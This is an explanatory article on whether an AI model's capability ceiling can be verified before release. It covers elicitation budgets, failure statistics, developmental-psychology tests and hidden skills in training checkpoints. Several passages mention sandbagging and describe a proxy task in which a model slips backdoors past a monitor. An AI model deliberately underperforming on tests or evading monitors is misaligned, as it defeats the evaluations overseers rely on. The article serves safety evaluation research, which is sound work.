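# Can a Learned System's Capability Ceiling Be Verified Before Deployment?

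## What it takes to show that a system cannot do something

A capability ceiling is an upper bound on what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The question of how to establish one arises mostly for large language models, which learn to continue text from very large collections of writing. Companies then adapt them for conversation, programming and other work. The models' skills emerge during training rather than being programmed in. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify* that developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and sometimes fail to find out even then.

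This ignorance matters most where an ability could do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Several large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. A developer that wants to release a model without those safeguards has to argue that the model stays below the threshold. This is an inability argument, a structured argument that a system is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. Tests provide much better evidence that a system has a capability than that it lacks one.

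### A ceiling holds for a budget

The same model can fail a task when a tester types a plain question and pass it with a worked example, a web browser, ten attempts or a few hundred training examples. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's best performance. It covers the wording of prompts, extra computing time while the model works on an answer, the scaffold (software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. All of this costs money or skilled labour, so a usable definition of capability has to fix how much of it to allow. Write S(e) for the score that a given model reaches on a given set of tasks under elicitation method e. The model's capability at budget B is then

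C(B) = the maximum of S(e) over all methods e that cost no more than B.

A floor is a claim that C(B) is at least some value, and a single method that reaches the value proves it. A ceiling is a claim that C(B) is at most some value, so it must hold for every method the budget allows, including those nobody has tried. The difference C(B) − S(e) is the elicitation gap. Testers know S(e) but not C(B), so they don't know the size of the gap.

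A model trained on the test questions can pass by returning stored answers, which proves little about its ability to answer new ones. If the success is genuine, it proves a minimum level of capability. With that condition, the asymmetry between what successes and failures prove follows from logic, and computer scientists have proved formal versions of it.

Without a budget, the definition would rule out almost nothing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and those probabilities are almost never exactly zero, so almost any text, including a working computer virus, has some tiny chance of appearing. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that mathematical possibility is too weak a criterion. They propose "accessible support" instead, meaning the set of behaviours a model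 can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) defines the idea more formally, with a capability boundary for each budget and a "finite-resource gap" between that boundary and what the same system would reach as the budget grows without limit.

B has to include money, expert hours, computing time, number of attempts, training data and the kind of access, since a person who holds a copy of the model can do things to it that someone using it through a website cannot. B also needs a date, because evaluators can try only the methods they know, and a method published next spring may fall well within this year's budget.

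### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a tester gives a model n independent attempts at tasks of one kind, always by the same method, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the success rate at the usual 95% confidence. For small p the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%.

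A success rate of 1% per attempt does not amount to inability when someone can try repeatedly, because the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Where a success is easy to recognise, as when a break-in either works or does not, the failed attempts take an attacker little more than computing time. To claim that an adversary with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, a tester must show that the success rate per attempt is below roughly one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 attempts without a success.

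Even these figures hold only under conditions that real tests often fail to meet. The attempts must be independent. If a misconfigured tool makes all 300 attempts fail, they provide about as much information as one. The tasks must also come from the pool that the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from such a set.

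The 3/n bound limits S(e) only for the method tested and does not bound C(B). If a tester runs ten methods with 300 attempts each, each bound has to loosen from 1% to about 1.8% for all ten to hold at once with 95% confidence. The success rate of an eleventh method would remain unknown, however many attempts the tester made with the first ten.

### From a test score to a bound on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, nevertheless defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluation has four steps. First, evaluators choose a risk measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden entry points) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. Second, they build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains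 easier parts of it, such as programming problems in which the model has to slip a backdoor past a monitor. Third, in a step called elicitation, a red team playing the attacker prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. Finally, the evaluators extrapolate from the proxy to the real deployment, preferably with conservative statistics.

Each step can fail on its own. A risk measure covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart add that an AI system may find routes to harm that people overlook. A proxy task can establish a ceiling only if success on it is necessary for success at the real task, so that failing the proxy implies failing the real task. Establishing a floor requires a proxy hard enough that passing it implies the dangerous ability. A very demanding test can therefore be strong evidence for a floor but useless for a ceiling, since a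 model might fail it and still cause the harm in some easier way.

Elicitation fails when evaluators stop too early or try the wrong methods. Human intuition does not reliably identify the right ones. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Redwood Research reports that AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model coached to work like a person might do worse than one left to its own methods. Extrapolation assumes that conditions in deployment stay the same as during the test, but scaffolds and training methods keep improving after release.

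Redwood Research also distinguishes two uses of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if inputs in deployment trigger behaviour that the test inputs did not. In both, evaluators replace the untrusted party with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

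Whether a red team can adequately stand in for the people who might misuse a model depends on its labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, its members are probably more skilled, and they can read the same published advances. Evaluators cannot compare headcounts in this way when they are standing in for the model itself. The model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. Training may also have left it with an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating mediocre human work. Evaluators then have to argue that their prompts or fine-tuning removed these causes of poor results. According to Redwood, how far elicitation succeeds at this is "a messy empirical question".

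### The argument that evaluations cannot set upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities. They argue that even more thorough testing cannot establish upper bounds while people infer capabilities from observed behaviour, mainly because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal. As evidence they cite a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When another team built a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

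They give two further reasons. First, models learn from material in their prompts, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while working on the task. Second, a model might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning can counter this where people have examples of good performance to train on, but no such examples exist for attacks that no human has discovered.

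The hacking figures show that modest spending could raise one early result by a factor of 14, even without repeated attempts. They don't prove the general claim, since later bounds may not be wrong by as much, but they do show that a first score should not be read as an estimate of the limit.

The best reply is that few decisions require knowing a system's absolute limit. Before a release, the practical question is whether the people who will have access could reach a dangerous result with the means they have. This sets a ceiling relative to a stated budget and user. Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this when they write that, for the risk of misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit. Evaluators may also have real advantages over attackers. They can work with a version of the model that never had safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while the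 public gets monitored access through a website. The rest of the reply is Redwood's comparison of labour and skill.

The reply works for a fairly narrow class of cases. The developer has to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, out of other hands, or attackers will have nearly the same advantages as the evaluators. It also has to repeat the tests as methods improve. The expected attackers should be amateurs, since Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a state. They also think it very likely that current evaluations miss important threats. For models whose weights anyone can download, Redwood Research itself says that a developer probably cannot replicate the entire research community. Evaluators are also at a disadvantage in numbers, since a red team of 100 may be more skilled than any user and yet make far fewer attempts than a million users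 together.

The reply has little force against a system that acts on its own, because the budget is then whatever the system can use for the task, and human attackers are no longer a guide to its size. A developer can defend a budget-relative ceiling against misuse by describing the user, but for autonomous action it has to make a case about the model's full potential. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet do that.

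### Claims without test conditions

If a ceiling holds only for a particular budget, a reported failure can't be used as a ceiling unless the report states the budget. Academic papers rarely state it. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from 2022 to spring 2026 and found 18,574 that test language models on applied work in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. They obtained readable full texts for 4,766. Among the 3,052 papers for which they could determine which test settings applied, 36 (1.18%) stated all the applicable settings.

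Papers report some test settings far more often than others. Of the full texts where a prompting strategy applies, 71.9% report it, but only 18.4% give the date of the test. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering, and 21.2% of the papers on such models say whether it was on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% say whether the model had any. Many readers see the abstract, and only 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning mode mention the mode. An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts state their conclusion as one about AI or language models in general. A conclusion such as "language models cannot interpret heart traces" may therefore be based on one older model with its reasoning mode off, without the reader being able to tell.

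Gringras and Salahshoor also find that the median paper tests a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on that index. The 10.45-point estimate is less reliable than the disclosure rates because the audit had to assume a test date for most papers. Among the 746 usable papers that state a test date, the median gap is 3.52 points.

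A language model did most of the coding, which was checked against human coders on a sample of papers. The audit covers academic applied research, so it does not measure how developers document their own safety tests. It also did not find that papers with negative conclusions lag further behind than papers with positive ones, which would have been the clearest evidence of a bias towards claims of inability. The audit did not re-run any of the studies, so it is unknown how many of the reported failures would become successes under better conditions.

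### Competence, performance and the line between eliciting and teaching

Linguists and psychologists have older terms for the difference between S(e) and C(B): competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction prominent in the 1960s to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from slips of the tongue, lapses of memory and distraction. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, an awkward prompt or a missing tool may keep a language model from showing an ability it has, and a tester observes only its performance.

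A stage-limited profile is a pattern of passes and failures typical of an early stage of development, such as that of a young child or an early checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at one point in its training). A tester who finds one may infer that the system is at that stage and lacks all the abilities that normally come later. This inference would spare the tester the search over methods, but it is valid only if abilities arrive in a fixed order and the failures reflect a lack of competence.

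Developers rely on a similar inference when they watch for precursor capabilities under their safety policies. These are easier skills that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee this order. A common cause could produce the precursor and the dangerous skill at the same time, or the dangerous skill could appear without a precursor. Their objection concerns forecasts about future models, but it also applies to an existing model with an immature profile.

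Fine-tuning seems a natural way to test for competence that a model's ordinary performance doesn't show. But if the model passes after further training, the training may have either elicited a skill it already had or taught it a new one. Li and Liu distinguish the two by the model's accessible support, the behaviours it can already reach. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation.

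Their mathematics shows how much the first kind can change. Training with rewards often includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The best solution under that penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A response that originally had a probability of one in 10,000 can become more likely than one that was almost certain if its reward is higher by a little over 9.2β, because the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2. A tester who made 300 attempts on the original model would have had a 97% chance of never seeing that response.

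Before fine-tuning, a latent skill and an absent one can look identical. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by how much information the training has to supply. For each training example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer given the model's prediction just before it learns from that example. The more strongly the model expected the answer, the fewer bits this takes. They add up the bits over n examples and subtract n times the average number of bits per answer for the finished model on new data. The difference, called the excess description length, measures how much generally useful information the model absorbed.

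Two hypothetical models start out guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, which gives each a loss of one bit per answer. If one answers almost perfectly after ten examples, its total loss over training is about 10 bits. If the other needs 5,000 examples before it improves, its total is about 5,000 bits. With a gap this large, it is reasonable to say that the first model already had the skill in some form and the second had to learn it, but real cases may fall anywhere between. The total also depends on the training algorithm, and Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so learning from a few examples suggests a latent skill but does not prove it.

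Li and Liu do not claim a sharp line either. They say accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. A behaviour that counts as new for a tester with ten attempts may count as rare for one with 10,000. For a ceiling, the resources the training requires matter more than how the training is labelled. If the users in question can afford the examples and have the access to train on them, the resulting skill is within their reach, whether or not the model had it beforehand.

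## Children's stage tests, and language models that answer like children

The practice of inferring missing abilities from an immature pattern of answers comes from developmental psychology, and its best-known form is the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He held that children's thinking develops through stages in a fixed order, each building on the reasoning of the one before. If he was right, one well-chosen task can reveal a good deal about what a child cannot yet do. Later psychologists made small changes to his tasks and got very different results, which started a long dispute about what failing a test proves. The inference is harder still with a language model, which may answer like a child simply because the prompt calls for one.

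### Piaget's stages and the conservation task

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a test of language models based on Piaget's theory, gives the usual ages for his four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn that objects still exist when they are out of sight. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children use words and other symbols and begin to consider other people's feelings. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to twelve, they start to reason logically about physical things, such as how to undo a change. In the formal operational stage, from about twelve, they start to reason from hypotheses and abstract statements.

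A conservation task is one way to test whether a child has reached the concrete operational stage. Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. To test conservation of number, the tester lays out two identical rows of counters and asks whether one row has more or both have the same. Once the child agrees that both have the same, the tester spreads out one row while the child watches and repeats the question. Younger children typically answer that the longer row now has more. Older children answer that the number is still the same, and they can usually explain why. They may say that the tester could push the counters back together, that the longer row has wider gaps, or that nobody has added or removed anything. Piaget took the younger children's answer to mean that they judge number by length and do not yet have a working concept of it.

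Even in Piaget's account, children do not gain all the abilities of a stage at once. Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)* puts conservation of number at about age six and conservation of volume at eleven or twelve. A tester who saw a nine-year-old fail a volume task would probably be wrong to conclude that the child could not conserve number.

### The naughty teddy bear

In the mid-1970s the psychologists James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson proposed that the procedure misled children, because an adult who deliberately lengthens a row and then asks about the rows seems to be asking about length. To remove that suggestion, they told the children about a naughty teddy bear that liked to escape from its box and spoil the game. After the child had agreed that the rows were equal, the experimenter acted surprised, took the bear out of its box and used it to push one row of counters out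 of place. The experimenter then asked the same question as in the standard task.

Eighty nursery children did both versions. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality*, which reviews this research, reports that when the numbers of counters were equal, 33 children (41%) passed the standard version and 54 (68%) passed the version with the bear. So at least 21 children failed the standard version but passed the one with the bear. The order also mattered, since 80% of the children who began with the bear passed that version, compared with 55% of those who did the standard version first.

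Several other teams found the same effect, and some found a larger one by making the change look less like part of a test. In 1979 Light, Buckingham and Robbins built the question into a game in which two children competed with equal amounts of pasta shells. The experimenter pretended to notice a dangerous chipped edge on one child's container and poured the shells into a wider one. Of the children who saw this, 70% said the amounts were still equal, compared with 5% under the traditional procedure.

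These results suggest that the standard task underestimates some children, but the version with the bear may overestimate others. When the bear disturbs the counters, the correct answer stays the same, so a child who watches the bear and ignores the counters can pass by repeating the first answer. Moore and Frye objected in 1986 that children might pass the bear version without any concept of number. With rows of seven counters, they found no statistically significant advantage for the bear, although two other teams did. A tester could check whether children are just repeating their first answer by having the bear take a counter away in some trials, which would make that answer wrong.

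The children's explanations give further grounds for doubt. When Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie tested 128 children aged four to six, 80% passed with the bear and 34% passed without it. When they counted only the children who also gave a logical reason for their answer, the figure with the bear fell to 25%, about level with the standard task. This criterion may be too strict, since a child can understand something without being able to explain it. McGarrigle and Donaldson had deliberately not asked for reasons because they thought the extra conversation might influence what the children did next.

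The psychologist Larsen pointed out in 1977 that no number of failures can refute a claim of hidden competence, because its defenders can always name another factor that might have interfered. A limit on the permitted changes and help, such as the budget in the definition of C(B), stops this regress. Within that limit, a test that is too awkward still produces a false ceiling. Simplifying the test to avoid this risks the opposite error, a false floor, where a system passes without having the ability. Every such simplification needs a control, such as the missing counter, to guard against that error.

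### Scores with and without help

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed measuring what children can do with help as well as what they can do alone. In an example that appears in the English collection *Mind in Society* (1978), two ten-year-olds working alone both solve problems up to the standard for age eight. An adult then helps each of them, for instance by demonstrating part of a solution or asking a leading question. With this help, one child solves problems up to the standard for age twelve and the other up to the standard for age nine. Vygotsky called the gap between the level a child reaches alone and the level the child reaches with help the zone of proximal development, which is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

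The unaided score of eight is accurate for both children. It measures what they do by themselves, which is the minimum they can do with support. But a teacher cannot tell from it that one child will get three years further than the other with help. Two language models with equal scores under a plain prompt may likewise have very different elicitation gaps.

Vygotsky thought the aided score showed abilities that were still maturing, and that a child would soon do alone what it could now do with help. For a child, then, the score predicts later ability. A released model may have the same help available from the first day, so for a safety decision the assisted result describes what it can do now. The result shows less clearly what the model itself contributes, because a leading question can give away most of the answer. One way to check is to give exactly the same help to a much weaker model.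 If the weaker model passes too, the success probably came from the help.

### Language models in the role of a child

McGarrigle and Donaldson's children may have misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. A language model can instead fail because it understands that the prompt calls for a wrong answer. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, tested whether models would do this when they played children. In their view, a model continues a text, and the prompt determines which persona the continuation belongs to. For example, when they gave GPT-4 the role of a father without a calculator, it behaved as if it could not work out an exact answer, though ChatGPT's default persona answers simple arithmetic questions correctly.

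The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023 that newer ones have since replaced. Each trial was a conversation between a parent and a child aged one to six. The researchers wrote the parent's lines, and the model produced all the child's replies. The conversations led up to false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. Psychologists use these tasks to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and intend.

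In the change-of-location task, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes to the playground. His mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. When Maxi comes back, the child's parent asks where he will look, and the correct answer is the cupboard, since he did not see his mother move it. In the unexpected-content task, the child sees a candy box and says what is probably in it. The parent opens the box to show pencils, closes it and asks what the child's twin sister will think is inside. The correct answer is candy. Three-year-olds often fail such tasks, and most children can solve them by age four and a half.

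Milička and colleagues prompted the model to play a child in three ways. The first prompt introduced a transcript of a conversation with a child of a stated age. The second, which they call chain-of-thought, had the model explain theory of mind as an expert in child psychology and then continue the conversation using this knowledge. The third included about 100 lines of real conversation from CHILDES, a database of recorded child speech, without stating the child's age. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and, in the prompts with stated ages, the sex of the child and parent. Neither change had a consistent effect.

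The experiment comprised 1,296 trials. The design implies that 720 used CHILDES excerpts and 288 used each of the other two prompt types. At each simulated age, each model did each task 12 times with the plain prompt, 12 times with the expert prompt and 30 times with the excerpts. With so few repetitions, the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one age. If six of 12 answers are correct, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21% to 79%.

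A coder classified the answers, and a second coder checked 30% of them and agreed on 95% of those. The share of correct answers leaves out replies such as "I don't know" or "in the kitchen", which suggest that the simulated child did not follow the conversation. Overall, correct answers became more frequent as the simulated child got older, and the six-year-olds mostly answered correctly. The language also grew more complex, as measured by the length of the replies and by how far a compression program could shrink them. Most of this growth came between ages one and two. Some simulated one-year-olds babbled, answering "Cup-cup!" for cupboard.

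The imitation was uneven. In the change-of-location task, GPT-4 gave a high proportion of correct answers even when simulating a one-year-old. Milička and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings reward some answers over others, had made it too accurate for the role. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo differ in more than this training, so the experiment cannot confirm the explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no age pattern with the expert prompt. In one conversation, a simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note calling this the mistake a typical two-year-old would make, so the answer was evidently a failed attempt at a childish error.

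For someone looking for a ceiling, the good results of the six-year-old personas matter most. They show that both models could produce the correct answers, so the younger personas' failures did not come from inability. Both stories are famous and were probably in the training data, along with descriptions of the age at which children fail them, so the correct answers may have depended more on memory than on reasoning about beliefs. That possibility weakens any claim about theory of mind. It does not weaken the finding about roles, because either way the models could produce the right answers and gave wrong ones when playing younger children.

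The model's answers followed the age of the child in the CHILDES excerpt, even though nobody had told it that age. A model may therefore perform worse because of the surrounding text alone, and a tester who fills a prompt with clumsy or mistaken examples could cause a failure without intending to. This differs from sandbagging because the model was playing the role that the prompt set up, and the experiment gave it no reason to conceal anything.

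Milička and colleagues conclude that every test of a model is partly a test of the examiner's skill in finding a suitable persona. They add that a model playing a human expert will probably reproduce human imperfections, even if it could do better. They call it inappropriate to claim that a language model lacks a capability, and prefer to say that the personas lack it. But they accept that no persona can exceed the limits set by the model's architecture and training data. A test can therefore reveal the model's own limit only if the role calls for at least that much ability.

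### Age instructions in newer models

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related question and got a different result. They built ten browser tasks inspired by the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test. The tasks include vocabulary, recalling strings of digits, reproducing block patterns and finding symbols quickly. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed them as agents that read the screen, click and type. In the baseline condition, the prompt gave the agent an age of 7, 10, 13 or 16.

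None of the six models improved steadily as the assigned age rose. GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points when assigned age seven, 49% at ten, 46% at thirteen and 52% at sixteen. Shen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents default to their maximum capabilities whatever age they are assigned. But nobody established that maximum, so the scores support only the narrower claim that an age instruction does not produce the developmental pattern.

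Shen and colleagues used older ages, different models and tasks that an agent carries out on a screen, so their study does not replicate the experiment with simulated children. A false-belief story also has a well-known childish answer that a model can reproduce, while a block pattern does not. This difference could explain why the role lowered performance in one study and not in the other, but no experiment has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of task.

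Scores on individual tasks also varied widely, even though the totals were flat. Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained 12% of the vocabulary points when prompted to answer as a seven-year-old, 79% as a ten-year-old and 24% as a sixteen-year-old. Besides the age in the prompt, the test itself differed, because it starts with different items at different ages. It also stops after a run of zero scores, so a model that starts poorly can lose many points. Still, an evaluator who had run only the version for seven-year-olds would have recorded a very poor vocabulary for a model that did well as a ten-year-old.

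In another condition, Shen and colleagues added constraints derived from recordings and writings of real children. Their software restricted the agent's vocabulary and reasoning steps, and it imitated a short memory by withholding or distorting information from earlier pages. With these constraints, the total scores of the four proprietary models rose with age or stayed level. GPT-5.4 went from 41% in the youngest age band to 50% in the oldest. The two models with freely available weights showed no clear age pattern.

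Unlike a role, a memory filter of this kind deletes information, so the agent cannot use it no matter how someone words the prompt. If users cannot switch the filter off, a developer could defend a ceiling for the agent and filter together, though the filter does not change the underlying model's own memory.

### Ages and stages as labels for models

The role-play experiments assign an age and look at the score, whereas Wang and colleagues calculated an age from the score. They wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's four stages, ranging from judging whether a covered ball is still on the table to putting a series of activities in order. To correct for guessing, they subtracted the share of points that random answers would earn and rescaled the rest, so that guessing scores 0 on average and perfect answers score 100.

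They then gave a sample of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and obtained 141 usable questionnaires. From most of these they fitted a formula in which

cognitive age = b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄,

where each A is the corrected score for one of Piaget's stages and the weights w₁ to w₄ stand in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. On the questionnaires that they had kept back, the formula ranked people by age very well, with a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and actual age.

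The formula gave OPT 6.7B, a small model from Meta, an age of 6.5. Of the other language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo got 16.1 and GPT-4 got 20.0. Such labels can mislead, because a model may be much weaker at some tasks than a person of the age it is given. In planning, GPT-4 scored 59.4, while adults scored 95.6. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.7, little better than guessing. OPT 6.7B did slightly worse than guessing on questions about whether hidden objects continue to exist, which Piaget thought children come to understand in their first two years.

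The formula is a weighted sum, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This matters little for people, because their abilities tend to grow together and a sixteen-year-old who cannot plan at all is rare. A language model's abilities may not grow together. Its cognitive age is the age of people with a similar weighted total, but the model may be unable to do what those people can do, or may have abilities typical of older people.

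Shen and colleagues converted their 2026 results to the scale of an intelligence test, on which 100 is average for a person's age. As a sixteen-year-old without added constraints, GPT-5.4 scored 103 overall. That score is ordinary for a teenager, but it combines about 167 for working memory with about 52 for visual and perceptual reasoning, so it describes neither ability. The low visual scores don't establish a ceiling either, because they come from one way of presenting the puzzles in a browser, and the model might do better with another.

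Wang and colleagues tested two elicitation methods on GPT-3.5-turbo. They had it reason step by step, and separately they took the most frequent of 40 sampled answers. Neither method raised the scores much, and they concluded that a model's cognitive abilities, like a person's, are hard to improve without external stimuli. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two methods and one model. Their comparison of two versions of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, shows how much additional training could change the scores. The version trained for conversation scored far higher at every stage than the version trained only to continue text, although the two also answered the questions in different formats.

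Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, define a stage as a property of how a response is structured rather than a stable trait of the respondent. They use the psychologist Robert Kegan's five stages, which describe how people make sense of their experience. At stage 3, for example, people depend largely on the approval of others, and at stage 4 they judge by their own values. A respondent completes 20 sentences, such as one beginning "When a promise is broken", and a rater assigns a stage to the answers as a whole.

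One of their experiments shows why this caution is necessary. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 138 sets of answers in the roles of people at stages 2 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 then identified the intended stage every time. Two human raters judged 46 of the sets, and their consensus matched the intended stage exactly for 65% of them and was never more than half a stage away. Gemini had produced recognisable stage 2 and stage 5 text on request, so an evaluator who had seen only the stage 2 answers would have had no grounds for concluding that it was limited to stage 2.

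Xiao and colleagues also had 29 models complete the sentences without any role. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did all the rating, placed most of the current frontier models between stage 4 and the transition to stage 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones. These ratings describe how the models write by default, with some uncertainty because a single model assigned them. They don't show what GPT-3.5 Turbo would have written if the prompt had asked for a more reflective person. The labels are rough for humans as well. When 83 people took the test, all three human raters agreed on the stage of only 23.

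### When a childlike profile is evidence of inability

A tester can check whether a role is causing a model to fail by changing the role and keeping the task the same. The model might answer first without a persona, then as a competent adult, then as a specialist. The tester should also remove childish language and mistaken examples from the prompt. If the score rises, the role caused at least part of the failure. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, so the higher score counts toward the model's capability under any realistic limit on testing effort.

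If the model fails in every role, inability becomes more likely, but the model may still lack a tool, misread the format or need more attempts. The tester has to check each of these possibilities, much as McGarrigle and Donaldson did with the standard conservation task, and needs controls to confirm that an easier version still requires the ability. If the model still fails after these checks, that is evidence of a ceiling for that task and budget.

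Results on children's stage tests are weak evidence about a language model's untested abilities, because the evidence suggests that models do not acquire abilities in the order children do. OPT 6.7B failed questions about hidden objects but scored well above chance on the meaning of everyday symbols, and GPT-5.4 remembered digits perfectly but solved fewer than one in six of the block patterns. A model that fails a task for seven-year-olds may therefore be able to do things that few adults can, so a low developmental age cannot replace a direct test of the dangerous ability in a safety decision.

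Knowing how a model was trained can make a childlike profile more informative. If developers trained it only on material for young children, or saved a copy early in training, they have reason to expect gaps regardless of how it answers. Inability is then a more plausible explanation than it would be for a finished general-purpose model playing a child. The training history still does not measure those gaps, because even an early checkpoint can have skills that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

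## Skills that form in training before prompts can reach them

A developer who keeps a model's checkpoints can look for when a skill first formed. The simplest way is to give every checkpoint the same prompts and see where the score rises. This shows when ordinary prompts begin to work, but the skill may have formed earlier. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) dated the two events separately in a small image model. Other researchers have since probed the checkpoints of language models, where the results are harder to interpret.

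### Small blue circles

Park and colleagues used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. They trained it on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. Each prompt was a list of numbers giving the circle's size and the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. They tested the model by asking for small blue circles, a combination it had never seen in training. A separate classifier, which had made no errors on held-out pictures, judged the colour and size of the results.

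Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the model drew something close to a kind of circle it had already learned to draw. When the training pictures differed more in size than in colour, for example, it tended to draw small red circles. Later it abruptly shifted towards drawing small blue ones. Park and colleagues suspected that the model had already learned to vary colour and size independently by the time of this shift, although it was still drawing the wrong circles.

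To test this, they took checkpoints from five training runs with different random starting values and tried three ways of asking for small blue circles. With the ordinary prompt, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others still failed at the end of the experiment.

The second method, overprompting, exaggerates the colour. If blue circles in the training data have average values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for red, green and blue, the tester asks for a stronger blue, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Park and colleagues tried five strengths and took the best result.

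The third method changes values inside the model. The model turns each prompt into a list of internal values, h, which they replaced with

h′ = h + αu − βv,

where u is the part of h that represents blue, v is the part that represents large size, and α and β set the strength of the change. They tried four values of each, or 16 combinations.

Overprompting and the internal change both produced small blue circles in all five runs, starting at about 6,000 steps. Neither alters the model's weights, so the checkpoints at 6,000 steps must already have contained what the model needed to draw them. A tester using only the ordinary prompt would have detected the skill about 2,000 steps late in some runs and missed it in others.

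### What the earlier failures show

None of the methods elicited the skill before about 6,000 training steps. Exaggerating a prompt and editing internal values intervene at different points, but both began to work at about the same step in every run. If the skill had been present all along and the methods had merely been clumsy, there would be no reason for both to start working at the same time. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens a prompt's influence on the picture, also helped only after that step.

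The early checkpoints also served as a control for the exaggerated prompt and the internal change. If either had been enough by itself to produce a small blue circle, it should have worked on any checkpoint that could draw circles. The same settings failed on earlier checkpoints and succeeded on later ones from the same run, so the difference in results came from changes in the model.

Park and colleagues go further and write that before the turn, no way of prompting can produce the right pictures. The experiment supports this only for methods that don't change the weights. A checkpoint from step 4,000 acquires the skill after about 2,000 more steps of the same training, even though the training data contains no small blue circles. A standard run of 20,000 steps took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so the extra training would take about two minutes. The checkpoint therefore has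 a fairly convincing ceiling if only prompts and internal edits are allowed, but almost none if two minutes of training is allowed too.

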